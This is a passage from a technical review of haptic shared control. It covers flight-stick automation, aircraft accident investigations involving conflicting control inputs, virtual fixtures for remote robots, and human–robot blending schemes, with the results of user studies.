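On a tight rein, the automation first alerts the pilot to a hazard, then pushes the stick towards a safe path if the danger grows. A pilot who needs to continue can push back. Goodrich and colleagues suggest that the automation should reduce or end its resistance once the pilot has shown a clear and informed intention. Sensors can measure how hard and how long the pilot pushes, but not whether the pilot understands the situation.

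On a loose rein, the automation can follow a route but can't fly the whole flight plan by itself. The pilot has to start each major turn or descent and, before landing, make an input to confirm that it is safe to continue. Without that input, the aircraft breaks off the approach. These regular tasks are meant to keep the pilot involved without requiring constant steering.

#### Trials of the scheme

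In early development, a person acted as the automation, using a second stick linked electronically to the participant's. This let the designers try out the "language" of pushes and vibrations before writing software for it.

Five pilots then tried the aircraft version in a moving simulator. The main worry was that turbulence would make it hard to point the aircraft at a route. According to Goodrich and colleagues, the pilots generally found the system easy to use, and all five rated it easy or very easy to learn. They usually rated the aircraft's handling slightly worse in turbulence. *Piloted Evaluation of the H-Mode* concludes that the scheme could complement or replace conventional controls. The trial had only five pilots and did not test a conventional system for comparison, so it is better evidence that people can use the scheme than that it improves on existing cockpits.

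Schutte, Goodrich and Williams did make a comparison in a larger experiment, reported in *Towards an Improved Pilot-Vehicle Interface for Highly Automated Aircraft*. Their 24 pilots flew a desktop simulator manually, with full automation, and with a simplified version of the scheme. In that version, the automation flew each straight part of the route and disengaged at the end. The pilot then turned the aircraft onto the next part and pulled the trigger to reconnect the automation. Pilots also had to do sums and watch for dots on the screen.

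| Measure | Simplified scheme | Comparison | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to notice that the automation had failed | 26.4 s | Full automation: 117.0 s | Yes |
| Correct answers about the flight when the screens went blank | 67% | Full automation: 62% | No |
| Mental workload (20-point scale) | 12.5 | Manual: 16.6 | Yes |
| Effort (20-point scale) | 12.5 | Manual: 15.6 | Yes |
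| Dots spotted | 81.4% | Manual: 75.5% | No |
| Sums answered per minute | 4.3 | Manual: 3.4 | No |

For flying without the extra tasks, 15 pilots preferred the simplified scheme, six full automation and three manual control. With the extra tasks, the numbers were 16, seven and one. Pilots most often rated full automation as the least work and manual flying as the most.

The difference in how quickly pilots noticed failures is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because the two groups faced different failures. With full automation, the failure left the aircraft circling, and the pilot had to notice this while doing other tasks. With the simplified scheme, the automation failed to reconnect after a turn, just when the pilot was trying to use it. Each group also had only eight pilots, and the times with full automation varied widely. A statistical test that allows for this unequal variation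 gives p = 0.065, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The simplified version also involved little shared control. The automation flew the straight parts and the pilot flew the turns, so they mostly traded control in small, predictable steps. The experiment therefore supports giving a supervisor regular tasks, but it provides little evidence on whether the pilot and the automation should push on the stick at the same time.

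It is unclear whether these pilots were instrument-rated, meaning qualified to fly in cloud. Schutte and colleagues say in their abstract that they were, but say in their description of the method that they were not and had between 50 and 300 hours of flying time. In both accounts, they were private pilots rather than airline crews.

### The haptic flight director

An ordinary flight director is a display that shows a pilot which way to steer to follow the planned path. A version by de Stigter, Mulder and van Paassen (2007), in *Design and Evaluation of a Haptic Flight Director*, used forces on the stick. When the pilot kept the stick centred, the automatic controller flew the aircraft. The pilot felt the controller's actions as forces and could add a command by moving the stick away from the centre:

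command to the aircraft = controller's command + pilot's stick movement

This is input mixing by addition, so the forces act differently from haptic guidance on a steering wheel. When a driver relaxes, the motor turns the wheel to its target angle. If the pilot relaxes here, the force moves the stick and adds an unintended command. The pilot therefore has to resist the force as a disturbance, even when they agree with the controller.

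Suppose the controller commands three units to the right. If the pilot keeps the stick centred, the aircraft gets the intended three. If the force moves the stick by one unit, the aircraft gets four or two, depending on the direction. A pilot who wants to fly straight has to move the stick exactly three units to the left and adjust it whenever the controller changes its command. This makes it hard for pilots to know when and how to disagree with the controller. It could also leave them with a poor sense of how the aircraft responds to the stick, which they would need if the controller failed.

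### Feeling the aircraft's limits

An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of conditions in which it can fly safely. It is bounded by limits on speed, the load that manoeuvres put on the wings, and the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air. If this angle gets too large, the aircraft stalls and loses lift.

Many older aircraft protect pilots from a stall through the controls. The Lockheed F-104 fighter, for example, had a stick pusher, which pushes the stick forward hard enough for the pilot to notice. Modern Airbus aircraft use fly-by-wire, the equivalent of steer-by-wire in a car. If the pilot pulls back too far, the computer limits what the aircraft does, but the stick stays where the pilot holds it. Van Baelen, van Paassen and colleagues (2021), in *Flying by Feeling*, classify this as input mixing. They argue that pilots may lose track of which protections are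 working because they can't feel them.

Their simulator also had a mode for sensor or computer failures, in which the aircraft loses its protection against stalling but keeps its other protections. The stick feels the same in both modes. They tested three ways of making the limits noticeable, mostly by having pilots recover from wind shear, a sudden change in wind that can force an aircraft close to a stall.

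| Design | What the pilot felt | Who tested it | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forces and vibrations | A tick when leaving the safe envelope, a stiffer stick closer to the limit, shaking at low speed, and a stick that moved towards the correction when centring it was not enough | 11 Airbus pilots | No significant change in flying performance, safety margins or workload |
| Vibrations only | Repeated ticks that indicated which way to correct, plus shaking at low speed | 24 private pilots | No significant change in any of these. Pilots lost 286 m of height with the vibrations and 294 m without |
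| Forces only | A stiffer stick, which also moved towards the required correction | 12 pilots with the forces, compared with groups that had vibrations or no help | Safer than vibrations on the first attempt |

The first two designs did not produce the expected benefits, although pilots liked them. Those who tested the first said they felt more aware of the situation, and they particularly liked the tick. Van Baelen and colleagues suggest that there were too few pilots to detect an effect, and that pilots naturally avoid the limits. In the second experiment, pilots improved so much over the first four attempts that practice may have hidden any effect of the vibrations. Pilots who started with the vibrations seemed to learn faster, but the statistical analysis did not confirm this.

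Van Baelen and colleagues describe the third design as haptic shared control because its forces guide the pilot's hand near the limits. The first design combined the same kinds of force with vibrations. On the first attempt, pilots with the forces lost an average of 316 metres of height, compared with 394 metres for those with no help and 400 metres for those with vibrations. The forces were clearly safer than the vibrations as measured by how far and for how long the aircraft exceeded its maximum angle of attack (p < 0.005). The comparison with no help is more important, but that difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.1).

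After four attempts, the researchers removed the forces. Performance immediately got worse, and several pilots said that information was missing. Strong steering guidance had a similar after-effect in the experiment with 32 drivers. The pilots who had never had any help eventually became about as safe as the others through practice.

Van Baelen and colleagues recommend using vibrations for training and forces in flight, provided the forces are always available. That condition is hard to meet because the forces depend on measurements of speed and angle of attack. A sensor failure could remove the forces or make them wrong when pilots most need to know the limits. The experiments also did not test how surprised pilots would respond, because the researchers had explained the cues in detail and the pilots knew that an emergency might occur.

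De Rooij, Van Baelen and colleagues (2023), in *Supplementing Haptic Feedback in Flight Envelope Protection Through Visual Display Indications*, added a display because pilots may not always know why the stick is pushing. Evidence from real aircraft is limited. In a flight test described in *Pilot-aircraft haptic feedback tests*, feedback through the stick and pedals slightly reduced sideways slipping in turns, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

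The technology is no longer the main obstacle to haptic control in aircraft. Active (motorised) sidesticks used to be too large, power-hungry or unstable for many aircraft. They are now in service in the F-35 fighter and in business jets such as the Gulfstream G500, where an electronic link moves the two pilots' sticks together. Airbus airliners still have passive sticks, which contain springs but are not linked to each other.

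### What accident investigators found

Some of the accidents most often cited in arguments about shared control involved conflict between two pilots, and others involved conflict between a pilot and automation.

| Case | Whose inputs combined or conflicted | What each could feel | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air France 447 (2009) | Two pilots, briefly | Neither felt the other's stick | 228 people killed |
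| AirAsia 8501 (2014) | Two pilots | Neither felt the other's stick | 162 people killed |
| Air France 011 (2022) | Two pilots | Each felt the other through linked columns | Landed safely |
| Colgan Air 3407 (2009) | A pilot and a stick pusher | The pilot felt the pusher | 50 people killed |
| Lion Air 610 (2018) and Ethiopian Airlines 302 (2019) | Pilots and automatic trim | The pilots felt the column get heavier | 346 people killed |

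#### Sticks that don't move together

On an Airbus airliner, each pilot has a separate sidestick, and neither stick moves in response to the other. If both pilots move their sticks, the computer adds the two commands and limits the total to what one stick could command alone. If one pilot pulls fully back and the other pushes halfway forward, the aircraft responds as if one pilot had pulled halfway back. A light and a spoken warning announce the double input, and either pilot can press a button to disable the other stick.

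Flemisch and colleagues pointed out in 2003 that these sticks give pilots no feedback about what other crew members are doing. The issue drew much more attention after the loss of Air France 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft lost its protection against stalling. The co-pilot in the right-hand seat pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, stalled and fell into the Atlantic.

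For most of the descent, only one pilot was commanding the aircraft, so two inputs cancelling each other was not the main problem. The pilot in the left-hand seat took control once, but the pilot in the right-hand seat took it back almost immediately without announcing it. Less than a minute before impact, the pilot in the right-hand seat said he had been holding the stick fully back for some time, and the captain, who had returned from a rest break, told him not to climb. With linked sticks, the pilot in the left-hand seat could have seen and felt much sooner that the stick was being held back.

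In its 2012 final report on the crash of Air France Flight 447, France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, noted that one pilot can't easily observe the other's sidestick inputs, but it did not list the unlinked sticks among the causes. It attributed the accident to inconsistent airspeed readings, inputs that destabilised the flight path, and the crew's failure to apply the right procedure or recognise the stall. The BEA said the pilots might have thought the aircraft was flying too fast when it was stalling, and the flight director might have led them to think their inputs were appropriate. The automation may therefore have influenced the pilot through a display after it had stopped flying the aircraft.

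Van Baelen and colleagues argue that warning pilots early that they are approaching the limits could prevent similar accidents. Yet the crew of Air France 447 did have a stall warning, which sounded continuously for nearly a minute. It stopped when the measured airspeed fell below the range the computer treated as valid, and came back when the pilot lowered the nose. A haptic warning using the same measurements could have had the same fault, and could have discouraged the correct action.

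The AirAsia 8501 crash provides a stronger argument for linking the two pilots' sticks. The Airbus A320 had repeated faults in the system that limits rudder movement. After the fourth fault, an electrical interruption disconnected the autopilot and removed the stall protection. Neither pilot corrected the resulting roll for nine seconds, and the aircraft banked 54 degrees. The co-pilot then pulled back on the stick until the aircraft climbed and stalled. During the stall, the captain pushed forward while the co-pilot kept pulling back, so the captain's input was only partly effective.

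Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, listed five contributing factors: a cracked solder joint, maintenance that had not fixed the recurring fault, the crew's response to that fault, the electrical interruption, and the crew's later actions, which led to a prolonged stall. It also recommended that the airline re-emphasise how one pilot should take control from the other. The committee did not list the lack of a physical link between the sticks as a factor, but the recordings clearly show one pilot partly cancelling the other's correct input without being able to feel it.

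#### Columns that do move together

Linked controls don't prevent such conflicts. On 5 April 2022, the crew of Air France 011, a Boeing 777 arriving in Paris from New York, broke off their approach and told air traffic control that the aircraft was not responding properly. The BEA found that the captain had been holding the column towards nose-down while the co-pilot made several stronger nose-up inputs.

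The 777's control columns are linked, but the link gives way under enough opposing force so that one pilot can still fly if the other's column jams. In this case, the pilots applied enough opposing force to separate the columns briefly. They regained control and landed safely on a second attempt.

Each pilot could feel a force but couldn't tell from the force alone what was causing it. A pilot who expects the column to move freely may mistake the resistance for a mechanical fault. That mistake would make things worse because, in the two-spring model, someone who responds to resistance by pushing harder also increases the force on the other person. A spoken "I have control" resolves the ambiguity if the other pilot hears it and lets go.

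#### A pilot who overruled a correct push

On Colgan Air Flight 3407, the protection against stalling acted through the control column. The Bombardier Q400 became too slow while approaching Buffalo, New York. A device shook the column to warn of a stall, and the captain pulled back instead of lowering the nose. A stick pusher then pushed the column forward, as designed, and the captain pulled against it.

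The US National Transportation Safety Board named the captain's inappropriate response to the stick shaker as the probable cause. The accident is an example of the problem de Winter raises, in which a person overrules automation that is right. It also shows the problem with the tight-rein rule, because an automatic system that gives way when the pilot resists firmly would have given way to this captain. A pusher too strong to overpower might have helped in this case, but would have been dangerous if a faulty sensor had triggered it.

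#### Automation that kept pushing the wrong way

In the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software Boeing had added that could trim the nose down automatically if a sensor measured a high angle of attack. On this aircraft, the column moves small surfaces at the back of the tail, while electric trim tilts the whole horizontal tail. Pilots use trim so they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the column.

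In both accidents, the sensor gave a false high reading. The same sequence could then repeat:

1. MCAS trimmed the nose down for up to about nine seconds.
2. The pilots felt the column get heavier and pulled back.
3. They pressed the trim switches to bring the nose up again, which also interrupted MCAS.
4. Five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS could start again.

On earlier 737s, pulling the column back stopped automatic nose-down trim. Boeing disabled this safeguard for MCAS because the software was designed to work while the pilot was pulling back. Pulling back, the pilot's most natural way of opposing the automation, therefore no longer stopped it.

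This conflict between people and automation doesn't fully fit either form of shared control. The pilots and MCAS used the same trim system at different times, but the pilots' column and the automatic trim affected the aircraft's pitch simultaneously through different surfaces. As in input mixing, the column's position alone no longer determined the aircraft's pitch.

The captain of Lion Air 610 countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who trimmed less. By the end, the force needed on the column had reached about 100 pounds (450 newtons). A design like the one proposed by Goodrich and colleagues would have backed down in response to the repeated resistance, but MCAS had no rule for doing so.

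The KNKT identified nine contributing factors in the Lion Air accident, including MCAS's dependence on a single sensor and mistaken assumptions about how pilots would respond. Another was that the pilots' manuals did not describe MCAS, so the crew had not been told about the system whose effect they could feel.

The crew of Ethiopian Airlines 302 had more information, because Boeing had issued guidance after the first accident. They switched off the electric trim but could not turn the manual trim wheel at the speed they were flying. After they switched the electric trim back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

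Ethiopia's investigators named the repeated MCAS inputs as the most probable cause of the crash. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed that MCAS had contributed, but objected that the investigators had given too little attention to how the crew used the electric trim and managed engine thrust. This dispute over how much the pilots' response mattered doesn't weaken the finding that the automation acted on false data.

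Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors and act only once for each high reading. It also limited the system's trim so that pilots can always counter it with the column alone. This limit follows the same principle as Abbink and Mulder's proposal to cap a steering motor's stiffness according to how strongly people can resist.

#### How often this happens

These investigations can establish how inputs combined in a particular accident, but not which arrangement is safer overall. Suppose unlinked sticks had contributed to two accidents in 200 million flights, and linked columns to one in 100 million. Unlinked sticks would have contributed to twice as many accidents, but at the same rate per flight.

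The comparison must also account for other differences between aircraft. Airbus airliners with unlinked sticks normally have computerised protection against stalling, which many aircraft with linked columns lack. If that protection prevents more accidents than the unlinked sticks contribute to, the Airbus design could have the lower accident rate even if linking the sticks would make it safer.

Investigators also rarely study conflicts that end harmlessly. If a pilot feels the other's input through a linked column and lets go within a second, or a stick pusher prevents a stall, nobody writes a report. Airlines already collect recordings from routine flights, which can show when both pilots moved their controls at once. Counting and timing these events would give a much better comparison of linked and unlinked controls than a handful of accidents does.

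## Experiments with remotely operated robots

Someone operating a distant robot gets less sensory information than a pilot in a cockpit. The robot's cameras often give little sense of depth, and the operator feels only the forces that the handle reproduces. Guidance through the handle can make up for some of this if the computer has data on where objects are or what the operator is reaching for.

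### Virtual walls and paths

Rosenberg (1993), in *Virtual fixtures as tools to enhance operator performance in telepresence environments*, proposed helping remote operators with computer-generated guides that he called virtual fixtures. They work like a ruler, which helps people draw a straight line because the pencil can't cross its edge. The operator feels a surface through the handle, but nothing is there at the remote site, so the surface can even pass through a solid object.

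Abbott, Marayong and Okamura, in *Haptic Virtual Fixtures for Robot-Assisted Manipulation*, distinguish fixtures that keep a robot out of forbidden regions from fixtures that guide it along a path. In the simplest versions, both act as springs with stiffness k:

wall's force = k × distance past the boundary

path's force = k × distance from the path

The wall and the path are both forms of haptic shared control. The wall exerts force only when the operator crosses the boundary, like steering guidance that acts only near the lane edge, while the path pulls all the time.

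Rosenberg suggested attractive fields but tested only walls in *The Use of Virtual Fixtures as Perceptual Overlays to Enhance Operator Performance* (1992). Eight people wore an exoskeleton, and a robot arm copied the movements of their right hand. Watching through a camera, they moved a peg as fast as they could from one hole to another, 4 or 16 cm away. The robot sent no forces back. Rosenberg made the walls from real acrylic sheets, hidden from the operator's view, so that the limits of motors would not affect the result.

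| Walls | Average time per peg | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.62 s | |
| Horizontal surface under the hand | 1.34 s | 17% |
| The same, plus a wall behind the hand | 1.23 s | 24% |
| The same, with the wall slanted towards the target hole | 1.05 s | 35% |
| The same, plus a small funnel at the hole | 1.07 s | 34% |

Rosenberg reported higher percentages, such as 45 per cent for the slanted wall, because he divided the time saved by the average of the two times.

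His best-known figure, an improvement of "up to 70%", measures something else. Fitts's law relates the time a movement takes to its difficulty, which depends on the distance A and the tolerance W, here the difference between the diameters of the hole and the peg:

difficulty in bits = log₂(2A / W)

Moving a 1.5 cm peg 16 cm to a 2 cm hole has a difficulty of log₂(32 / 0.5), or 6 bits. Dividing difficulty by the time taken gives a rate in bits per second. With the funnel and a tone that rose in pitch near the hole, six people raised their rate by 70 per cent, from 2.76 to 4.69 bits per second. Their average time fell by 41 per cent, from 1.54 to 0.92 seconds.

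Practice probably explains part of that gain, because Rosenberg tested the walls on successive days. In a later session without walls, six people averaged 1.27 seconds. The time of 0.92 seconds is 28 per cent shorter than that.

One of the walls, a horizontal surface, stopped people from moving their hand up or down. This made them faster, even though software already kept the robot at the height of the holes and such movements had no effect on the peg. In another test, people rested their idle left hand on a surface that seemed to lie just in front of the holes, and took 15 per cent less time. Some of the benefit therefore came from a better sense of where things were, rather than from guiding the working hand.

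### Why delay spoils force feedback

A long-distance connection delays both the operator's commands and the forces sent back. Suppose the operator's hand moves at 10 cm per second and signals take 0.25 seconds to make the round trip, about the time a radio signal needs to reach a geostationary satellite and return. When the robot touches a wall, the operator's hand moves 2.5 cm past the wall's position before the operator feels the contact. If the handle and robot act as if joined by a spring with a stiffness of 300 newtons per metre, the operator is by then commanding a push of 7.5 newtons.

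Delay can also make the handle unstable. A spring should push back according to where the hand is now, but a delayed spring pushes according to where it was T seconds ago. If x is the hand's position and v its speed, then for a short delay:

force ≈ −k x + k T v

The first term is the ordinary spring force. The second pushes the hand in the direction it is already moving, so it adds energy where friction would remove it. Unless the arm and the handle provide enough damping to cancel this term, the hand and the robot can oscillate more and more widely. Designers can counter this by adding damping, which makes the handle feel sluggish, or by softening the spring, which makes a hard wall feel soft.

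The operator's own computer generates a virtual fixture, so the fixture avoids the round trip to the robot. In *The Use of Virtual Fixtures to Enhance Operator Performance*, Rosenberg (1993) repeated the peg task with six people and added a delay between the exoskeleton and the robot.

| Average time per peg | No delay | 250 ms delay | 450 ms delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No walls | 1.27 s | 1.73 s | 1.84 s |
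| Surface for the idle hand | 1.08 s | 1.34 s | 1.54 s |
| Slanted wall and a stop at the hole | 1.08 s | 1.19 s | 1.10 s |
| Slanted wall and funnel | 1.04 s | 1.08 s | 1.06 s |

The longer delay increased the task time by nearly half without walls but barely at all with the funnel, since operators could slide along the walls without waiting to see where the robot was. The surface for the idle hand did little to offset the delay, so the guidance itself mattered. However, the holes did not move during these trials. If an object moves at the remote site, the wall stays in its old place until the computer receives and uses new measurements.

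### Surgery, aircraft and maintenance

Rosenberg imagined a surgeon sliding a scalpel along a groove in an invisible sheet of glass. The glass would also stop the blade from cutting too deep. Stryker's Mako arm, used in knee and hip replacements, applies the idea at close range. The surgeon moves the saw, and the arm resists when the blade reaches the edge of the planned cut. A virtual wall suits this task because the surgeon can plan the boundary from a scan and the robot can track the bone.

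Remote pilots face more open surroundings and can't feel the aircraft turn or accelerate, so some experimental control sticks push back harder as the aircraft nears an obstacle. At a narrow gap, simple repulsion makes the pilot feel resistance to a safe route. The sideways forces from the two edges cancel in the middle, but both edges also push the stick backwards. A pilot who can see that the gap is wide enough can push through, as long as the stick's position still commands the aircraft.

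Operators use remote arms for maintenance where radiation or deep water keeps people out. The handle reproduces contact forces imperfectly, and engineers have put much effort into making this feedback more accurate. *A Task-Specific Analysis of the Benefit of Haptic Shared Control During Tele-Manipulation* tests guidance as an alternative way to help the operator.

### Guidance in the wrong place

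Most experiments give the computer a perfect model of the remote site. Van Oosterhout (2012) points out in *Robustness of Haptic Shared Control Against Model Inaccuracies During Telemanipulation* that full automation would be a far better solution if such a model existed. De Winter makes the same argument about lane keeping. Guidance therefore has to be useful even when the model is slightly wrong.

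Van Oosterhout tested inaccurate guidance by deliberately shifting the path. Fourteen people used a motorised handle to insert a simulated welding tool into a tube 30 mm wide, with a clearance of 0.1 mm. They had no guidance, accurate guidance, or guidance that was off by 7.5 mm (half the tube's inner radius) or 17.5 mm (at the tube's edge).

Near the tube, the guidance had a stiffness of 300 newtons per metre. Holding the tool at the true entrance took 2.25 newtons with the smaller error and 5.25 newtons with the larger one, roughly the weights of 230 and 535 grams. Once the tool is inside, the tube's wall bears this sideways force, but the tool rubs against the wall. If the friction coefficient were 0.3, pushing the tool in would take an extra 0.7 or 1.6 newtons, respectively. A tool that tilts under the sideways force can also jam, which causes a longer delay than friction does.

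Guidance with the smaller error still improved performance and reduced effort compared with no guidance. *Haptic shared control improves hot cell remote handling despite controller inaccuracies* reports the same benefits for an error of 7.5 mm. It concerns the shielded rooms where operators will repair radioactive parts of ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in France. The favourable result does not apply to the larger error, which van Oosterhout had expected to cancel the benefit.

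These operators could slow down and had the rim of the tube as a landmark, advantages that drivers in an emergency lack. *Haptic Shared Control in Tele-Manipulation* (van Oosterhout, Wildenbeest and colleagues, 2015), the published version of the study, found no evidence that better force feedback helped people detect inaccurate guidance or cope with it.

The weight of the operator's arm can cause a similar error. If 9 newtons of it rests on guidance this soft, the tool sags 30 mm below the path, four times the smaller deliberate error. Van Oosterhout prevented this with an upward force that acted whenever the tool dropped below the path.

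### Working out what the operator wants

With a fixture, someone has to decide in advance where the tool should go. In shared autonomy, the robot estimates the operator's goal from their movements and helps them reach it, usually through input mixing.

Suppose a robot hand starts midway between two cups, and the robot gives each an even chance of being the operator's goal. The operator nudges the joystick slightly left. People reaching for the left cup make this movement 60 per cent of the time, and people reaching for the right cup 30 per cent of the time. Bayes' rule multiplies each earlier probability by the chance of the movement and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

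probability of left cup = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.67

The next movement starts from this new probability. The table adds a firm push left and then a correction to the right.

| Movement | Chance if the goal is the left cup | Chance if it is the right cup | Probability of left cup | Robot's share of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 0.50 | 0% |
| Slightly left | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 8% |
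| Firmly left | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.89 | 50% |
| Slightly right | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.73 | 15% |

The last column uses a rule from Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*. They measure uncertainty as entropy, H, scaled to equal 1 when every goal is equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The robot's share is 1 − H. For two goals with probabilities p and 1 − p:

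H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This makes the robot cautious. At a probability of 0.67 for the left cup, it contributes very little, and a single movement away from that cup returns most of the control to the operator.

The robot then looks for the position that minimises a weighted sum of squared distances from the operator's commanded position and from each possible goal. With the weights that Genua and colleagues used, and ignoring obstacles and speed limits, the solution is an average:

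position = H × operator's position + (1 − H) × average of the goals, weighted by probability

In an example with the cups 20 cm to either side, the operator commands a point 5 cm to the left. After the firm push, the weighted average of the goals is 15.6 cm to the left, and the hand heads for a point about 10 cm to the left. The hand won't reach the cup until the operator or further evidence brings it closer. If an obstacle stood between the cups, averaging the goals could cause the same problem as averaging two steering angles.

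The robot's confidence also depends on its list of possible goals. If the operator wants a spoon behind the left cup but the list includes only the cups, each movement towards the spoon raises the robot's confidence that the goal is the left cup. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025) note in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* that greater confidence usually brings more assistance, and that poor inference leads to frustrating conflicts. Here, the robot would give more assistance towards the cup, and the operator would have to work against it to reach the spoon.

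#### Early user studies

Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A policy-blending formalism for shared control*, set out a general scheme in which the robot predicts the person's goal and then blends its command with theirs. Their user study indicated that the blend should depend on the robot's confidence in its prediction and on the user.

A robot that waits until it is confident gives no help early on, when the person may need it. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared autonomy via hindsight optimization*, instead chose the action with the lowest expected remaining cost:

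expected cost = Σ (probability of goal × cost of reaching that goal after the action)

If two cups stand on a high shelf, raising the arm makes either one easier to reach, so the robot can start helping before it knows which one the person wants. People finished tasks faster and with less input this way than when the robot first predicted their goal and then blended its commands with theirs. But their ratings were mixed, because some minded giving up control to save time.

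#### The 20-person study

Genua and colleagues tested their method on 20 people, with an average age of 22, who used a game controller to pick three items in a set order from a crowded bin. Six items were possible goals. The robot tracked each person's gaze as well as their joystick movements, since people tend to look at what they are about to pick up.

One comparison method was given the target in advance. It left the operator in full control until the hand came near the target, then moved the hand there automatically. The other method was not given the target, and pulled the hand towards the possible goals according to their distance.

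| | Inferred goal | Known goal, help only when near | Help according to distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per item | 4.4 s | 11.2 s | 24.7 s |
| Total joystick input | 19.7 | 49.8 | 108.1 |
| "I felt I was in control" (1 to 7) | 5.65 | 5.80 | 3.10 |
| Effort (1 to 7) | 1.95 | 2.95 | 4.50 |

Inferring the goal was even faster than knowing it, because the robot started helping earlier. It reached 90 per cent confidence after 2.6 seconds on average. The distance-based method did badly because the items lay close together, so it could pull the hand towards the wrong one.

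When the robot inferred the operator's goal, it had 68 per cent of the control on average, compared with 23 per cent when it helped only near the target, yet people felt equally in control. This fits the earlier finding that people judge control partly by whether they get what they want. The robot usually aimed for the right target in this task, because the operators were following instructions and every target was on its list. Nobody did the task without help, so the study doesn't show how shared control compares with working alone.

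### Blending with a learned policy

Newer robots can act without a list of goals or a planned path by using a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the plate", into movements. The model learns from recordings of many tasks, but can fail when objects are in unfamiliar places.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, let people correct such a model with a game controller. The model acts alone until the person moves the joystick. The researchers compared three rules for what happens then:

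- **Takeover:** The person has full control until they release the joystick.
- **Equal blending:** The robot averages the two commands.
- **Agreement-weighted blending:** The model's share depends on the angle θ between the two commands.

The third rule sets the model's share at:

α = 1 / (1 + e^(−6 cos θ))

When the operator's and the model's commands point the same way, the model gets 99.8 per cent of the control. It gets half when they are at a right angle and 0.2 per cent when they are opposite. At 60° the model still has 95 per cent, so an operator who wants a moderate correction has to push in an exaggerated direction.

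Fourteen people did two tasks in simulation. Thirteen of them also used a real arm, which they watched through a webcam, to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup. They did not know which rule was active.

| | Model alone | Person alone | Takeover | Equal blending | Agreement-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in simulation | 8.3% | 44.0% | 65.5% | 44.0% | 75.0% |
| Success with the real arm | 8.3% | 34.5% | 77.4% | 64.3% | 67.2% |
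| Time the person was active, real arm | 0% | 100% | 44% | 45% | 43% |
| Workload in simulation (0 to 100) | | 49.0 | 32.2 | 53.1 | 31.1 |
| Workload with the real arm (0 to 100) | | 53.8 | 36.2 | 38.5 | 41.2 |
| First choices, real arm | | 0 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

With the real arm, all three rules did significantly better than the person alone. In simulation, only agreement-weighted blending clearly raised the success rate. Equal blending didn't help there, probably because one task required a long movement directly opposite to the model's, so the two commands largely cancelled out.

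Takeover had the highest success rate with the real arm, although Zhou and colleagues did not test whether it was reliably better than the two kinds of blending. Takeover is traded control in short turns, but it avoids most of the handover problems seen in cars because the operator is already watching and holding the joystick, the arm can wait, and no motor is pushing against the operator's hand. The result is a reason not to assume that simultaneous control is always better, but it is little evidence about how a handover would go for a driver who has been looking at a phone.

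The benefit also depends on how well the human and the model each perform alone. In ten altered simulation tasks, the model alone succeeded 15 per cent of the time and an expert alone 98.8 per cent. With the shared methods, the expert succeeded 93 to 97 per cent of the time, slightly less often than alone, but the average time fell from 46 seconds to between 11 and 13. In a set of simulated kitchen tasks, where the model alone already completed 91 per cent of the steps, agreement-weighted blending raised this to 95 per cent, with human input only 14 per cent of the time.

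### When people would rather keep control

Zhou and colleagues also tested a 40-year-old man with quadriplegia and long experience of controlling robots, who used large joysticks that he could move with his shoulders. With the real arm, sharing control cut his times by 15.5 per cent and left his success rate unchanged. He still ranked working alone first, and rated its workload at 27.5, compared with 37 to 44 for the shared methods. He had not been trained in those methods, and might have changed his mind with practice. But Zhou and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Gopinath and others in which some of the 17 participants, four of whom had spinal cord injuries, also preferred keeping control to getting the best performance. People who depend on a robot arm every day may care more about moving it as they choose than about saving a few seconds.

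The sense of agency also depends on who else is involved. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people to imagine four household robots and rate their sense of agency on a five-point scale. Ratings were about 0.9 points lower for a robot that acted by itself after they had taught it than for one they controlled themselves. They were 1.9 points lower for a robot programmed by the manufacturer and 2.0 points lower for one operated remotely by a hired professional. Teaching the robot preserved more agency than having another person operate it. When the risk was higher, as in preparing a snack for a child with allergies, people placed more weight on keeping control. Participants only imagined these robots, but Yang and colleagues also cite an experiment by Collier and others with a real grasping task, in which more autonomy improved performance but reduced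 the sense of agency.

Liang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Shared Autonomy*, found the opposite pattern. Thirty people, in three groups of ten, used two robot arms to handle blocks and test tubes. One group had no help. In the other two, the robot sometimes took over one arm, triggered by a geometric rule in one group and by signs of frustration in the operator's face, pulse and movements in the other. Average ratings of overall control were 5.8 out of 10 without help, 6.5 with the geometric rule and 7.4 with the frustration trigger. The groups were small, so this is only suggestive. The emotion detector also identified the correct state, out of seven, only 26 per cent of the time, so the higher rating may have little to do with reading emotions.

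The experiment also caused a mild form of the confusion that de Winter predicts. Each time the robot took over, the screen showed a message and the handle moved under the operator's hand. Some operators were concentrating so hard on the camera view that they missed the message and briefly resisted the arm.

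## Cars on the road: vehicle tests, owner surveys and rules

In many cars on sale, the driver and a motor can both turn the steering wheel. Lane centering uses the motor to steer continuously towards the middle of the lane. When the driver also steers, lane centering may stay on, pause or switch off, depending on the make. Designs that keep it on while the driver steers within the lane are called cooperative steering.

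### What happens when the driver steers

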